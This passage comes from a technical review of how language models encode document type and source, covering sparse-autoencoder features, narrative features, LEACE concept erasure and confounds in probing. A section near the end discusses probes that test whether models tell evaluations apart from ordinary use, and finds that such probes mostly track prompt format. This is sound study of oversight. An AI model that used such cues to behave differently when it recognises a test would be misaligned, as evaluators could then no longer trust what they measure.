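where $p(i)$ is the share of documents containing feature $i$ and $p(i,j)$ the share containing both. The value is 0 for unrelated features and 1 for features that always occur together. If two features each appear in 5 per cent of documents and both appear in 4 per cent, it is 0.86. To avoid obvious pairs such as "dog" and "pet", the researchers kept only those whose labels had dissimilar meanings.

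In 5,000 documents from the Pile, features for questions and answers tended to occur with features for software, and features for biography with features for categories. When the researchers read the texts, they found that the first combination came from Stack Exchange and the second from Wikipedia articles that list their categories. So a source can show up as a combination of features, none of which is specific to that source. The researchers searched for pairs of features, so their result doesn't rule out a single feature for either site. They also ran the model on the texts without testing whether its predictions depend on these features.

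### Why token-by-token training suits document type badly

A standard SAE processes each token separately. Tokens from the same document have similar activations, so He and colleagues shuffled the activations during training to make the data more varied. As a result, training does not reward a feature for staying active throughout a court opinion.

Training for sparsity can even make an SAE less likely to learn such a feature. Suppose each activation combines one of ten common words with one of four document types. An SAE could learn 14 features, ten for words and four for types, and use two of them on each token. It could also learn 40 features, such as "'the' in a statute", and use only one per token. The second option is sparser, and an SAE with tens of thousands of features has enough for it, at least for frequent words. A model could then have a single direction for legal text that the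 SAE splits across dozens of features.

Bhalla and colleagues found more than 50 features whose descriptions mention "the" in a single layer of the Neuronpedia SAE. They don't report whether these features differ by document type, but they think standard SAEs are biased towards features of individual words.

Their alternative sets aside a fifth of the features as high-level features and adds a term to the training loss. For the high-level strengths $z_t^{(i)}$ at token $t$ of text $i$, one half of the term is

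$$-\log \frac{\exp\, s\!\left(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(i)}\right)}{\sum_j \exp\, s\!\left(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(j)}\right)},$$

averaged over texts, where $s$ measures how similar two lists of strengths are. The other half swaps the roles of the two tokens. The loss is low when the features at a token resemble those at the previous token of the same text more than those in other texts. The comparison with other texts is essential, since features that never changed at all would otherwise be a perfect solution. The remaining four fifths of the features are free to vary from token to token.

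This made the high-level features steadier with little or no loss in reconstruction quality. Bhalla and colleagues joined a biology question, a letter by Charles Darwin, a Wikipedia article about *Animal Farm* and a mathematics question into one text. The most active features changed at the boundaries, although some stayed active into later, unrelated passages. The researchers suggest that the model itself still retained the earlier context.

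Replacing their loss with a plain penalty on changes between neighbouring tokens made probes using five features 7 percentage points less accurate at identifying the subject of an exam question and 10 points less accurate at identifying which question a token came from. Contrasting each token with a random earlier one, not just the previous one, made probes 11 points more accurate at identifying the question but 10 points less accurate at identifying parts of speech.

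In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) first measured how long a feature's signal lasts in standard SAEs. If the score along a feature's direction averages 1, rises to 5 where the feature is active, and has fallen to 2 twenty tokens later, the signal has kept a quarter of its rise, $(2-1)/(5-1)$. In Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, the signals faded more slowly in real documents than in sequences of sentences from different documents. So the residual stream keeps some information that depends on the document as a whole, even at tokens where the SAE marks the feature as inactive.

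They then built this persistence into the SAE. Each feature $j$ has a state that carries over from one token to the next. At token $t$, the state $m_t$ is a weighted average of the new input $a_t$ and the previous state:

$$m_t = (1-\lambda_j)\,a_t + \lambda_j\,m_{t-1}.$$ With $\lambda_j = 0.5$, the state halves after one token without new input, and with $\lambda_j = 0.99$ it takes 69 tokens. Training chooses $\lambda_j$ for each feature, so nobody has to decide beforehand which ones should last. Most features turned out to be fast. A probe using only the slowest could identify the subject of the current exam question almost as well as one using features chosen with the help of the subject labels.

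Both studies relied heavily on exam questions, which differ in subject but are all the same kind of document. Topic and document type both stay the same throughout a text, so training for consistency does not separate them. The slow features could include some for register, but these tests would not have revealed them.

### Features for narrative

*Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models*, by Liu and colleagues, is the most thorough test of whether models use features of this kind. It covers GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, with published SAEs for every layer. It defines narrativity as the average of three ratings from 1 to 5: whether a passage follows one or a few central characters (agency), whether events follow one another in time, and whether the passage creates a world that a reader can imagine.

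The passages came from 18 genres, including fables, memoirs, legal texts and scientific abstracts. Language models rated 13,530 of them, and the researchers used these ratings to find the features. They reserved a separate set of 394 passages, rated by humans, for the tests. For each feature, they averaged its strength over all tokens of a passage and kept the feature if the averages had a rank correlation of at least 0.5 with narrativity. This left 695 features in GPT-2, 2,529 in Gemma and 1,211 in Llama, less than 1 per cent of the features in each model.

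When the researchers switched off all of a model's selected features, the correlation between a passage's narrativity and the increase in loss was 0.83 for GPT-2, 0.86 for Gemma and 0.84 for Llama. For random sets of the same size, it was between 0.01 and 0.07. However, the random sets did not match the selected ones in layer or typical strength. Removing features that are more active on stories tends to raise the loss more on stories, whatever the features represent. The result is good evidence that the models use these features, but it doesn't show that the features represent narrative.

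The effect on the models' writing is more informative. Liu and colleagues gave Gemma and Llama 450 pairs of prompts, one for a story and one for an explanation on the same topic. Turning the features off lowered the agency rating by 1.86 points for Gemma and 1.53 for Llama, compared with 0.36 and 0.06 for random features. The other two ratings fell by 1.0 to 1.4 points. Three of the researchers also compared 90 pairs of Llama's stories, one written with these features off and one with random features off, without knowing which was which. In 78 pairs, the majority judged the story written with random features off to be more story-like.

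Some of this was general damage, including repetitive text and replies saying that Llama didn't know what to write, but the drop remained when the researchers excluded short and repetitive outputs. In one case, the genre seems to have changed. When they removed only the features most closely related to agency, Llama answered a request for a story about repairing a bicycle with repair advice. Removing these features also lowered the rating for event sequences more than removing the event-sequence features did, so the three groups are not independent controls.

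Liu and colleagues then measured accuracy on several benchmarks. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, relative to removing random features, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Benchmark | Task | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| XStoryCloze, English | Choose the right ending for a short story | −9.1 ± 2.3 | −6.4 ± 1.9 |
| XStoryCloze, Russian | Same | −7.6 ± 2.3 | −0.7 ± 1.7 |
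| XStoryCloze, Chinese | Same | −5.0 ± 2.0 | +0.2 ± 1.3 |
| XStoryCloze, Hindi | Same | −5.3 ± 1.7 | −1.2 ± 1.4 |
| CosmosQA | Answer questions about personal blog stories | −2.8 ± 2.2 | −1.6 ± 0.9 |
| OpenBookQA | Answer elementary science questions | +2.6 ± 2.5 | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| TruthfulQA | Prefer true answers to common misconceptions | +2.8 ± 2.2 | +2.5 ± 2.2 |
| FaithDial | Prefer faithful replies to made-up ones | −2.0 ± 1.2 | −0.7 ± 1.1 |
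| BEGIN | Prefer supported replies to unsupported ones | +0.5 ± 1.6 | +0.5 ± 1.4 |

The features came from English passages, so the effect on Gemma in three other languages suggests that they don't just respond to English words. Llama shows no clear effect outside English. The science questions are a better control for CosmosQA, where the effect is small, than for XStoryCloze, because the science questions and CosmosQA both require the letter of an answer, while XStoryCloze compares the probabilities of whole endings.

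The last three benchmarks test the theory that language models make things up by using their storytelling abilities. If the theory is right, removing the features should improve all three scores, but only the TruthfulQA score improved.

### Narrative, genre or short sentences?

Average narrativity ranges from 1.36 for legal texts to 4.54 for fables. Liu and colleagues' averages and spreads for each genre imply that about three quarters of the variation in narrativity is between genres. A feature that depended only on genre could therefore correlate with narrativity at up to about 0.86, far above the threshold of 0.5.

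Correlations within a genre are a better test. Liu and colleagues attribute their weakness to the narrow range of narrativity within most genres. A standard formula estimates how much of the weakening this explains. If the overall correlation is $r$ and the spread within a genre is a fraction $u$ of the overall spread, the expected correlation within the genre is

$$r' = \frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}.$$

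The last column below applies this to a feature that barely meets the threshold, with $r = 0.5$ and an overall standard deviation of 1.25. The formula assumes a straight-line relationship with equal scatter everywhere, so its results are rough.

| Genre | Standard deviation of narrativity | Median correlation of SAE features, three models | Expected from narrow range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fables | 0.30 | 0.17 to 0.21 | 0.14 |
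| Nineteenth-century novels | 0.68 | 0.34 to 0.38 | 0.30 |
| History | 0.82 | 0.42 to 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Legal texts | 0.32 | 0.04 to 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Scientific abstracts | 0.38 | 0.06 to 0.07 | 0.17 |
| US Supreme Court | 0.68 | 0.25 to 0.28 | 0.30 |

In fables, novels and history, the features correlate with narrativity at least as well as one would expect, so they do more than distinguish genres. In legal texts and abstracts, they barely correlate with it at all. Fables vary as little in narrativity as legal texts do, so a narrow range can't fully explain the weak correlation in legal texts. The selected neurons do little better on legal texts, with correlations of 0.06 to 0.09. The features may represent properties that vary among stories but are mostly absent from legal prose, such as a character's feelings.

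Many of the labels describe punctuation or grammar, including "punctuation and sentence endings" for a Gemma feature with a correlation of 0.86, so some of these features may only reflect sentence length. Every passage in the dataset has five sentences. A feature with a strength of 6 at each full stop and zero elsewhere would therefore average 0.5 in a 60-token story and 0.15 in a 200-token legal passage. It would look like a narrative feature even though it only reflected sentence length.

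A punctuation label may describe where a feature is active but not what it represents. Luo and colleagues found that fast features were active at nouns more often than the frequency of those tokens would predict, and slow features at punctuation and conjunctions. They relate this to earlier evidence that language models gather information about the context at such tokens. A feature active at full stops could therefore carry information about the whole passage.

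Comparing the feature's strength only at full stops would help separate the two explanations. If the feature reflects only sentence length, it should be equally strong at the full stops of a story and of a statute, but if it carries information about the passage, it should be stronger in the story. Liu and colleagues averaged its strength over whole passages, so their results can't distinguish between these cases.

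## How source information is laid out, and what removing it does

A probe or a sparse-autoencoder feature tests one direction at a time, but telling many sources apart may take several. The texts from each source might also form their own cluster in activation space, and the two arrangements are compatible. If the activations from each source scatter around an average, the averages of two sources define a line, those of three a triangle and those of four a tetrahedron. In general, $C$ averages span at most $C-1$ dimensions, the number needed to represent a posterior over $C$ sources. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) reports that, in Qwen3-4B, three related languages form a triangle and four form a tetrahedron.

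If the averages are far apart compared with the scatter, an algorithm can find the clusters without labels. If they are close together, the sources overlap in most respects, and finding the direction that separates them takes labeled examples.

### Five domains without labels

Aharoni and Goldberg (2020), in *Unsupervised Domain Clusters in Pretrained Language Models*, looked for clusters of sentences from the same source in language models' activations. They took 2,000 English sentences from each of five collections: film and television subtitles, medical documents, European Union legislation, translations of the Koran, and software manuals. They averaged each model's last-layer activations over each sentence, then used a standard clustering algorithm to sort all 10,000 sentences into 5, 10 or 15 clusters.

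Each cluster takes the label of its most common collection, and the score, called purity, is the percentage of sentences whose own label matches their cluster's. In one version, the researchers first compressed the averages with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps only the directions along which the data vary most.

| Model | 5 clusters, no PCA | 5 clusters, PCA | 15 clusters, PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
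| word2vec (one fixed vector per word) | 45.9 | 53.7 | 73.4 |
| BERT-base (masked) | 85.7 | 87.7 | 88.4 |
| RoBERTa-large (masked) | 69.9 | 80.6 | 89.9 |
| GPT-2 (left to right) | 37.8 | 70.3 | 82.6 |

Masked models, which learn to fill in missing words from the words on both sides, did best. Aharoni and Goldberg suggest this is because a left-to-right model uses only the preceding words. In a sentence of 20 tokens, GPT-2's first few activations have almost no context, but they count as much as later ones in the average. Without PCA, GPT-2 did worse than plain word vectors, but with PCA it did much better than they did. So its activations contained the information, but other variation kept the clustering algorithm from finding it.

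The five collections differ in topic, genre and register, and the errors suggest that all three played a part. Topic may explain why a subtitle that mentioned the International Criminal Court was grouped with the legislation. But personal pronouns or question marks, which are signs of conversation on any topic, appeared in 61 per cent of the 372 sentences wrongly grouped with the subtitles, compared with 40 per cent of the whole corpus.

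### Linear erasure

Clustering shows that source is prominent, but not which part of the activation carries it. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023), short for "least-squares concept erasure", gives a method for removing a label from a set of activations while changing them as little as possible.

They proved that a linear probe can learn nothing about the source exactly when every source has the same average activation. (This refers to the usual training losses, not to accuracy.) An equivalent condition is that no entry of the activation covaries with any label. If a share $p_j$ of the texts comes from source $j$, the covariance between entry $i$ and that label is

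$$\mathrm{Cov}(x_i, z_j) = p_j\,(\mu_{ij} - \mu_i),$$

where $\mu_{ij}$ is the average of entry $i$ within source $j$ and $\mu_i$ is its overall average. For any entry, these covariances add up to zero over the $C$ sources, so the last one follows from the others. This is why removing $C$ sources costs at most $C-1$ dimensions. An older method that repeatedly trains a probe and deletes its direction can cost far more. On 18 parts of speech in the masked model BERT, it removed 360 dimensions without fully erasing the label, while LEACE removed 17.

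The formula is

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,(x - \mu).$$

The matrix $W$ rescales the data so that they vary equally in every direction, $P$ keeps only the part that covaries with the labels, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. With two sources, this usually simplifies to

$$r(x) = x - \frac{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\;\delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the difference between the two averages and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Every text moves along $\delta$, by an amount that depends on its other entries too.

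Belrose and colleagues give a small example with four points. The first number in each point could represent the topic (1 for immigration, −1 for housing), and the second could be the topic plus the source (1 for a court opinion, −1 for a forum thread).

| Document | Before | Second number set to zero | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court opinion on immigration | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Forum thread on immigration | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
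| Court opinion on housing | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Forum thread on housing | (−1, −2) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

The court opinions average (0, 1) and the forum threads (0, −1), so $\delta = (0, 2)$. The covariance matrix has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), and its inverse has rows (2, −1) and (−1, 1). The fraction in the formula equals $(x_2 - x_1)/2$, so LEACE subtracts $x_2 - x_1$ from the second number and leaves $(x_1, x_1)$.

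Setting the second number to zero also makes the averages equal, but the mean squared change is 2 instead of 1, because this deletes the second number's topic information as well as its source information. LEACE keeps the topic information. Before erasure, the forum thread on immigration is equally far from the court opinion on immigration and the court opinion on housing. After erasure, it coincides with the court opinion on immigration.

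Zeroing a good probe's score does not erase the source either. Here the perfect probe is $x_2 - x_1$. Projecting it out, with the formula from the first section, moves the averages to (0.5, 0.5) for the court opinions and (−0.5, −0.5) for the forum threads. The averages still differ, so a new probe could learn something about the source. Erasure has to remove the direction along which the averages differ, which is generally not the direction that best predicts the label.

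### Erasing source from document embeddings

In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025) applied LEACE to embedding models, which turn a whole document into one list of numbers. Documents with similar meanings should get similar lists. Most of these models are masked language models trained further on a very large number of text pairs.

The researchers tested ten embedding models on two kinds of task. In the first, they pooled summaries of US congressional bills, presidential executive orders and newspaper articles, all labelled with the same set of 21 policy topics. They sorted the documents into 21 clusters and measured how well the clusters matched the topics. The second task used summaries of US Supreme Court cases from Wikipedia, the legal database LexisNexis and the legal website Oyez. For each summary, they checked whether the nearest other document was the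 summary of the same case from the other source.

The table gives averages over the ten models, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Sources | Measure | Before erasure | After erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bills, newspapers | Topic purity | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| Orders, newspapers | Topic purity | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Bills, orders | Topic purity | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| Bills, orders, newspapers | Topic purity | 0.28 | 0.41 |
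| LexisNexis, Wikipedia | Same case found | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| LexisNexis, Oyez | Same case found | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Oyez, Wikipedia | Same case found | 0.56 | 0.75 |

Every model improved in every row, though two barely improved on orders and newspapers. Removing just one or two of several hundred dimensions made topic much easier to see.

Bills, orders and news articles are different genres, so erasing their source also erases genre and register. The court summaries isolate source better, because all three collections contain the same kind of text about the same cases. LexisNexis and Oyez both publish technical summaries, and before erasure these were much easier to match with each other than LexisNexis summaries were with Wikipedia's. So even within one genre, the sources differ enough in style to affect the distances.

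Fan and colleagues found that erasing the outlet did not improve retrieval of English news articles from dozens of outlets. Many outlets supplied only a handful of articles, so their averages are unreliable and may mostly reflect what those articles were about. Topic can also affect the averages of large sources. If bills are more often about defence than newspaper articles are, the difference between the two averages includes some information about defence, which LEACE also removes.

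The researchers ran the same procedure with language as the label. On Swiss court summaries in German and French, one model found the matching summary 18 per cent of the time before erasure and 75 per cent afterwards. These gains are larger than any in the table, but language is a much more obvious property than source and affects nearly every word. The gains are therefore little evidence of how strongly a model represents the difference between two English sources.

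### Removing a source without knowing it

If sources form clear clusters, we should be able to remove source information without labels. Kiepura, Ash and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?*, tried two simple methods. One deletes the first principal component, the direction along which the documents vary most. The other finds clusters with k-means, which groups documents around averages, and then applies LEACE as if the clusters were the sources.

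They measured how well a new linear probe could still identify the source of documents not used to fit the eraser. They scored the probe by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random document from a given source above a random document from another source. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Sources and model | Nothing removed | First component removed | k-means clusters erased | True sources erased |
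|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bills, politicians' tweets (E5-small) | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Bills, orders, newspapers (E5-small) | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Three sets of court summaries (E5-small) | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Three sets of court summaries (MiniLM) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.61 |

On bills and tweets, the clusters worked as well as the true labels. With three sources, a single component cannot capture all the differences between the averages, because they form a triangle. But the result in the last row has a different cause. In MiniLM, the two strongest components covered only 27 per cent of the plane in which the averages of the three court collections differ, compared with 87 per cent in E5-small. The k-means clusters in MiniLM were almost unrelated to source.

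A linear probe could still identify the source almost perfectly in both models, so the three collections form clusters in one model and differ along directions hidden by larger variation in the other. How source is laid out depends on the model as well as the texts. For Oyez and LexisNexis alone, deleting the first component or the k-means clusters made the source clearly harder to identify in the three E5 models but had almost no effect in the other seven.

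Kiepura and colleagues also trained sparse autoencoders on the embeddings and selected the 32 features most closely related to the k-means clusters. The linear probe still scored 0.995 on the court summaries after they projected out these features' directions. When they instead used LEACE to remove everything that covaries with the 32 feature scores, the probe's score fell to 0.73. As in the four-point example, deleting the directions that indicate a source can leave the source detectable, because other directions correlate with them. Random features lowered the score almost as much, to 0.74, so the breadth of the removal mattered more than the choice of features.

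### What linear probes miss

Even erasing the true sources left linear scores a little above 0.6. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) explains that the guarantee covers only the data used for fitting. Averages estimated from a few thousand documents do not exactly match those of new documents.

After Kiepura and colleagues erased the true sources from the three sets of court summaries, a nonlinear probe (a small neural network) still identified them with an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.62 for the linear probe. This can happen even when the sources have equal averages. Suppose that, along some direction, forum threads always score 0, while court opinions score −1 half the time and 1 the other half. Both average 0, so a linear probe learns nothing, but the absolute value of the score identifies the source perfectly.

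Real activations do differ in spread. In *Exploring How LLMs Capture and Represent Domain-Specific Knowledge*, Hipolito Garcia, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues (2025) calculated one standard deviation per layer from the activations at the last token of a question. In several left-to-right models, this number separated questions about mathematics, medicine, law and the humanities. The questions differed in subject rather than document type, but the result shows that a difference between kinds of text need not lie along any direction.

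The gap between linear and nonlinear probes also appears on other data. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports that LEACE lowered a probe's accuracy on a two-way label only from 88.0 to 84.5 per cent. Methods for nonlinear erasure exist, but according to *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), earlier ones offer limited guarantees of complete removal. Some past successes may also reflect poor probes. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) describes cases in which the information was still present but the probe was hard to train. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical method can hide a label from every nonlinear probe without damaging the rest of the activation, unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

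The document tasks did not require complete removal of source information. On the three sets of court summaries, the share of cases in which the matching summary was among the ten nearest documents rose from 63 to 80 per cent after LEACE was applied, even though a neural network could still identify the source. Distances between documents depend heavily on the sources' averages, which LEACE had made nearly equal.

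### From embeddings to a predictor

Embedding models get further training that next-token predictors don't, and Fan and colleagues point out that this training often uses batches of texts from a single source. The model then only has to distinguish texts within a source, so different sources may end up in different regions as a side effect. The clear clusters in the E5 models could come from this training rather than from learning to predict text. Aharoni and Goldberg's models had no such training, so their clusters are better evidence about predictors. However, GPT-2 was the weakest of the models in the table that use context.

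The mathematics carries over completely, because the averages of $C$ sources span at most $C-1$ dimensions in any set of activations, and LEACE can make those averages equal. The shortcut of deleting the first principal component probably does not carry over. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that this component accounts for about 96 per cent of the variance in GPT-2's activations, but only 4 per cent without the first token of each text. Deleting it from GPT-2 would therefore mostly remove what is special about first tokens. In Pythia-160M the share stays near 90 per cent without that token, so the component must reflect something else there, and source is only one candidate. In a case study in *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025), deleting the top component at one layer mainly changed the format of a model's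 answer to a multiple-choice question.

The larger difference is that a predictor has later layers, which may or may not use the source information. Better clustering after erasure shows that source affected the distances between embeddings, but not whether a predictor relies on that information.

Belrose and colleagues tested how much language models rely on parts of speech by erasing part-of-speech information at every layer and measuring the loss. They fitted LEACE at the first layer, passed the altered activations to the second, fitted it again there, and continued to the last layer. In LLaMA-7B, the loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 0.69. In Pythia-6.9B, it rose from 0.64 to 3.57, which is worse than the 2.66 achieved by a predictor that uses only how common each token is. Losing grammatical categories alone should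 not make a model that bad, so part of the increase probably comes from feeding later layers activations unlike any in training. Removing a random subspace is a weak control for this kind of damage, because such a subspace usually contains little of the variation in the activations.

The same paper shows why a probe cannot replace the test. Erasing part-of-speech information from one layer of BERT at a time had a mild effect on predictions up to layer 8 and the largest effect at layer 11. But linear probes for parts of speech work best in earlier layers. Similarly, the deeper layers of Mistral-7B, where classifiers did better, may not be where that model uses genre, if it uses genre at all.

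For the 22 subsets of the Pile, erasure would remove at most 21 of the several thousand dimensions in a large Pythia model's residual stream. If the loss then rose much more than after erasing an unrelated label with a similar share of the variance, that would be good evidence that the model relies on source. If the loss hardly changed, the model might still be using source, because the nonlinear parts of each layer could recover it, as the small nonlinear network did for the court summaries.

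## Whether a probe reads document type or something that goes with it

Probes and linear erasure both start from labeled examples, so both pick up anything that differs between the labeled groups. Suppose a researcher's court opinions are mostly about immigration and the forum threads mostly about computers. A probe that separates them could be reading document type or topic, and its score would be the same either way. Topic is a confound here, meaning a property that varies with the label. For document type, the main confounds are topic, vocabulary, layout, length, punctuation and the dataset that supplied the label.

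### Six confounds

Topic can account for a large part of a genre classifier's score. In *BERT Goes Off-Topic*, Roussinov and Sharoff (2023) fine-tuned masked language models to recognise six genres, including news reports, product reviews and instructions. For each of 25 topics, they trained one classifier on the documents closest to the topic and another on those furthest from it, then tested both on new documents close to the topic. With 1,000 training documents per genre, RoBERTa-large reached an average F1 of 94.9 (out of 100) after on-topic training and 78.8 after off-topic training. With 30 documents per genre, the scores were 77.0 and 52.1. Guessing would give about 17, so a good deal of what the classifiers learned, but not all of it, was tied to topic.

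Vocabulary is a less clear-cut confound, because word choice is part of register. A probe that identifies legal prose by "herein" is using a real sign of the register. But counting words would work too, so the probe's success doesn't show that the model has combined such signs into anything more general.

Layout can depend on the software used to extract a text rather than on the text itself. Mansour and Heckel point out that the program used to extract text for the web corpus DCLM-Baseline often puts a blank line after each sentence. Because line breaks are tokens, a probe trained on activations averaged over tokens could identify this corpus from its share of line breaks.

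Length differs between collections as well. Mansour and Heckel found a median of 253 tokens per text in C4, 410 in FineWeb and 665 in DCLM-Baseline. A probe can still detect length when activations are averaged over tokens. In GPT-2, for example, the first token's activations are far larger than those of later tokens. If some entry is 3,000 at the first token and near zero elsewhere, its average is 30 over a forum reply of 100 tokens and 3 over a court opinion of 1,000. A threshold on that entry would separate forum replies from court opinions of about those lengths almost perfectly. Cutting all passages to the same length removes this clue.

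Punctuation alone can identify authors and genres to some extent. *Pull out all the stops* (2019) classified documents using only the sequence of their punctuation marks. In a collection with more than 600 authors, it correctly classified 18 of 23 test documents by the novelist William Dean Howells. Dialogue has many quotation marks and statutes have many semicolons, so a probe could separate novels from statutes by these tokens.

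The dataset is the hardest confound to remove. Roussinov and Sharoff took all their reviews from Amazon, all their instructions from Stack Exchange and all their encyclopedic articles from Wikipedia. They deleted numbers and punctuation and cut windows of 1,000 characters at random positions, which reduces superficial differences. But genre and source still coincide completely in their corpus, so even a perfect score wouldn't show whether a classifier had learned genre or source.

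### How strong a confound has to be

A confound does little harm if the training data contain enough exceptions to it. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated about 380,000 English sentences from a grammar, each with a known tense, voice, sentiment and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They then made two labels, such as science and positive sentiment, occur together more and more often in the training data. Probes on Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B tracked the labels about equally well at correlations up to 0.5, and less well above that.

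The sentences were short and artificial, so the exact limit may not apply to real documents. Still, a moderate link between topic and genre need not ruin a probe if the training set includes exceptions such as court opinions on software and forum threads about visas. The link seems to be moderate on the web as a whole. Wettig and colleagues got 0.10 for format and topic, on a scale where a correlation of 0.5 between two evenly split yes-or-no labels would be about 0.19. In a corpus with one source per genre, the correlation is 1, and collecting more of the same data can't help separate source from genre.

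### Control tasks and text-only baselines

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much of a probe's score could come from memorising. They trained probes to read parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, the same one wherever the word appeared, and trained new probes on these labels. A probe can predict these labels only by identifying each word and memorising its label.

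A linear probe was 97.2 per cent accurate on the real labels and 71.2 per cent on the random ones. A small neural network scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity. It was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the network, so the network's high accuracy is much weaker evidence about what ELMo represents. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0 points).

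A probe for document type may memorise sources rather than words, so the random labels should be assigned to sources. Suppose there are ten sources, five of court opinions and five of news reports. The researcher puts each source in group A or group B at random, trains a probe to predict the group, and tests it on new documents from the same sources. If this probe scores 0.93 and the genre probe scores 0.95, recognising sources could account for nearly all of the genre score. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes a control of this kind, with one random label for each position in a chain of reasoning, and a second control that shuffles the real labels within each position. For genre, the second control would shuffle labels within each source, so it would need sources that contain several genres, such as a newspaper's website with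 reports, columns and recipes.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are unlike natural language, because the best strategy for them is pure memorisation. This objection is reasonable if the aim is to judge a probe's general ability, but it matters less here, where the risk is that the probe may memorise sources.

A second check is to train a classifier on the text alone. A good method, from *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), is to use the same kind of classifier and the same data split as for the probe, and to try words, word pairs, short character sequences and length as inputs. Activations are computed from the text and can't contain more information about the label than the text does, so a sufficiently powerful text classifier could match any probe. The baseline should therefore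 stay simple. If the probe beats it, the model has made something easier to read than it was in the word counts.

*Structured but Silent* (2026) makes such a comparison for probes that predict which capabilities a user's request calls for. On ordinary requests, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B was 94.0 per cent accurate and a word-count classifier 83.3 per cent. On 220 requests with misleading surface cues, the probe scored 60.5 per cent and the classifier 38.6. The probe's lead doubled, which is good evidence that it read more than words. But its accuracy fell by more than 30 points, so surface cues had probably contributed a lot to the original 94 per cent. A similar test for genre could use a news report of a trial, which shares much of its vocabulary with the court's opinion.

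### Tests and ordinary requests

Document type can also confound probes for other properties. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced several probes to the features behind them. One feature behind a sentiment probe partly encoded domain, and one behind a truth probe was active on factual claims in newswire style.

Researchers have used probes to find out whether a language model distinguishes tests from ordinary use, but they usually train these probes on benchmark questions and chat messages, which also differ in format. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) separated a prompt's format from whether it was a test by collecting four groups of prompts for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. She trained the standard probe on only the first and third groups below, matched for length, and a second probe on all four. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each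 probe classified as tests at layer 24.

| Prompts | Context | Format | Standard probe | Second probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions from three benchmarks | Test | Benchmark | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| First turns from MuTual, a dialogue dataset | Test | Free | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| User requests from ShareGPT | Ordinary use | Free | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ShareGPT requests rewritten as benchmark items | Ordinary use | Benchmark | 94.5 | 7.2 |

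The standard probe was clearly responding to format. When another language model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrote the ordinary requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems, the probe classified 94.5 per cent of them as tests. Rewriting the requests in an academic tone, without changing their structure, left the share at about zero. This suggests layout mattered far more than register, although the probe's scores could have shifted slightly without changing that percentage.

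Devbunova concludes that the second probe learned the underlying context, because format no longer predicted the label. But the probe may have learned to recognise the datasets instead. Its test prompts came from the same four groups as its training prompts, and one corpus supplied the entire free-format test group. If the four group averages do not lie in one plane, a flat boundary can separate any two of them from the other two. If each group also stays close to its average, a linear probe can learn any division of the groups, even a meaningless one.

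A control task could check this. There are three ways to split the four groups into pairs. One is by context and another is by format. The third puts benchmark questions with ShareGPT requests and MuTual with the rewrites, which matches neither property. If a probe learns this third split as easily as the split by context, the 7.2 per cent error is not evidence that the model represents context.

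Results on other datasets already suggest that the second probe recognises MuTual rather than tests in general. It classified every MuTual prompt as a test, but none of 920 prompts from the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench. The safety prompts may contain nothing that indicates a test, since they look like ordinary, if harmful, requests. But the opening line of a MuTual dialogue, taken out of its exercise, doesn't obviously indicate a test either.

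In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave the same four groups to 32 models and measured how well the models' own judgments separated tests from ordinary use. The best AUC was 0.622, and some models that had done well on chat transcripts fell to chance. They attribute this to the models' reliance on format. The MuTual prompts may also contribute, since a model can't recognise a test from a line that contains no sign of one.

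### One concept, 36 directions

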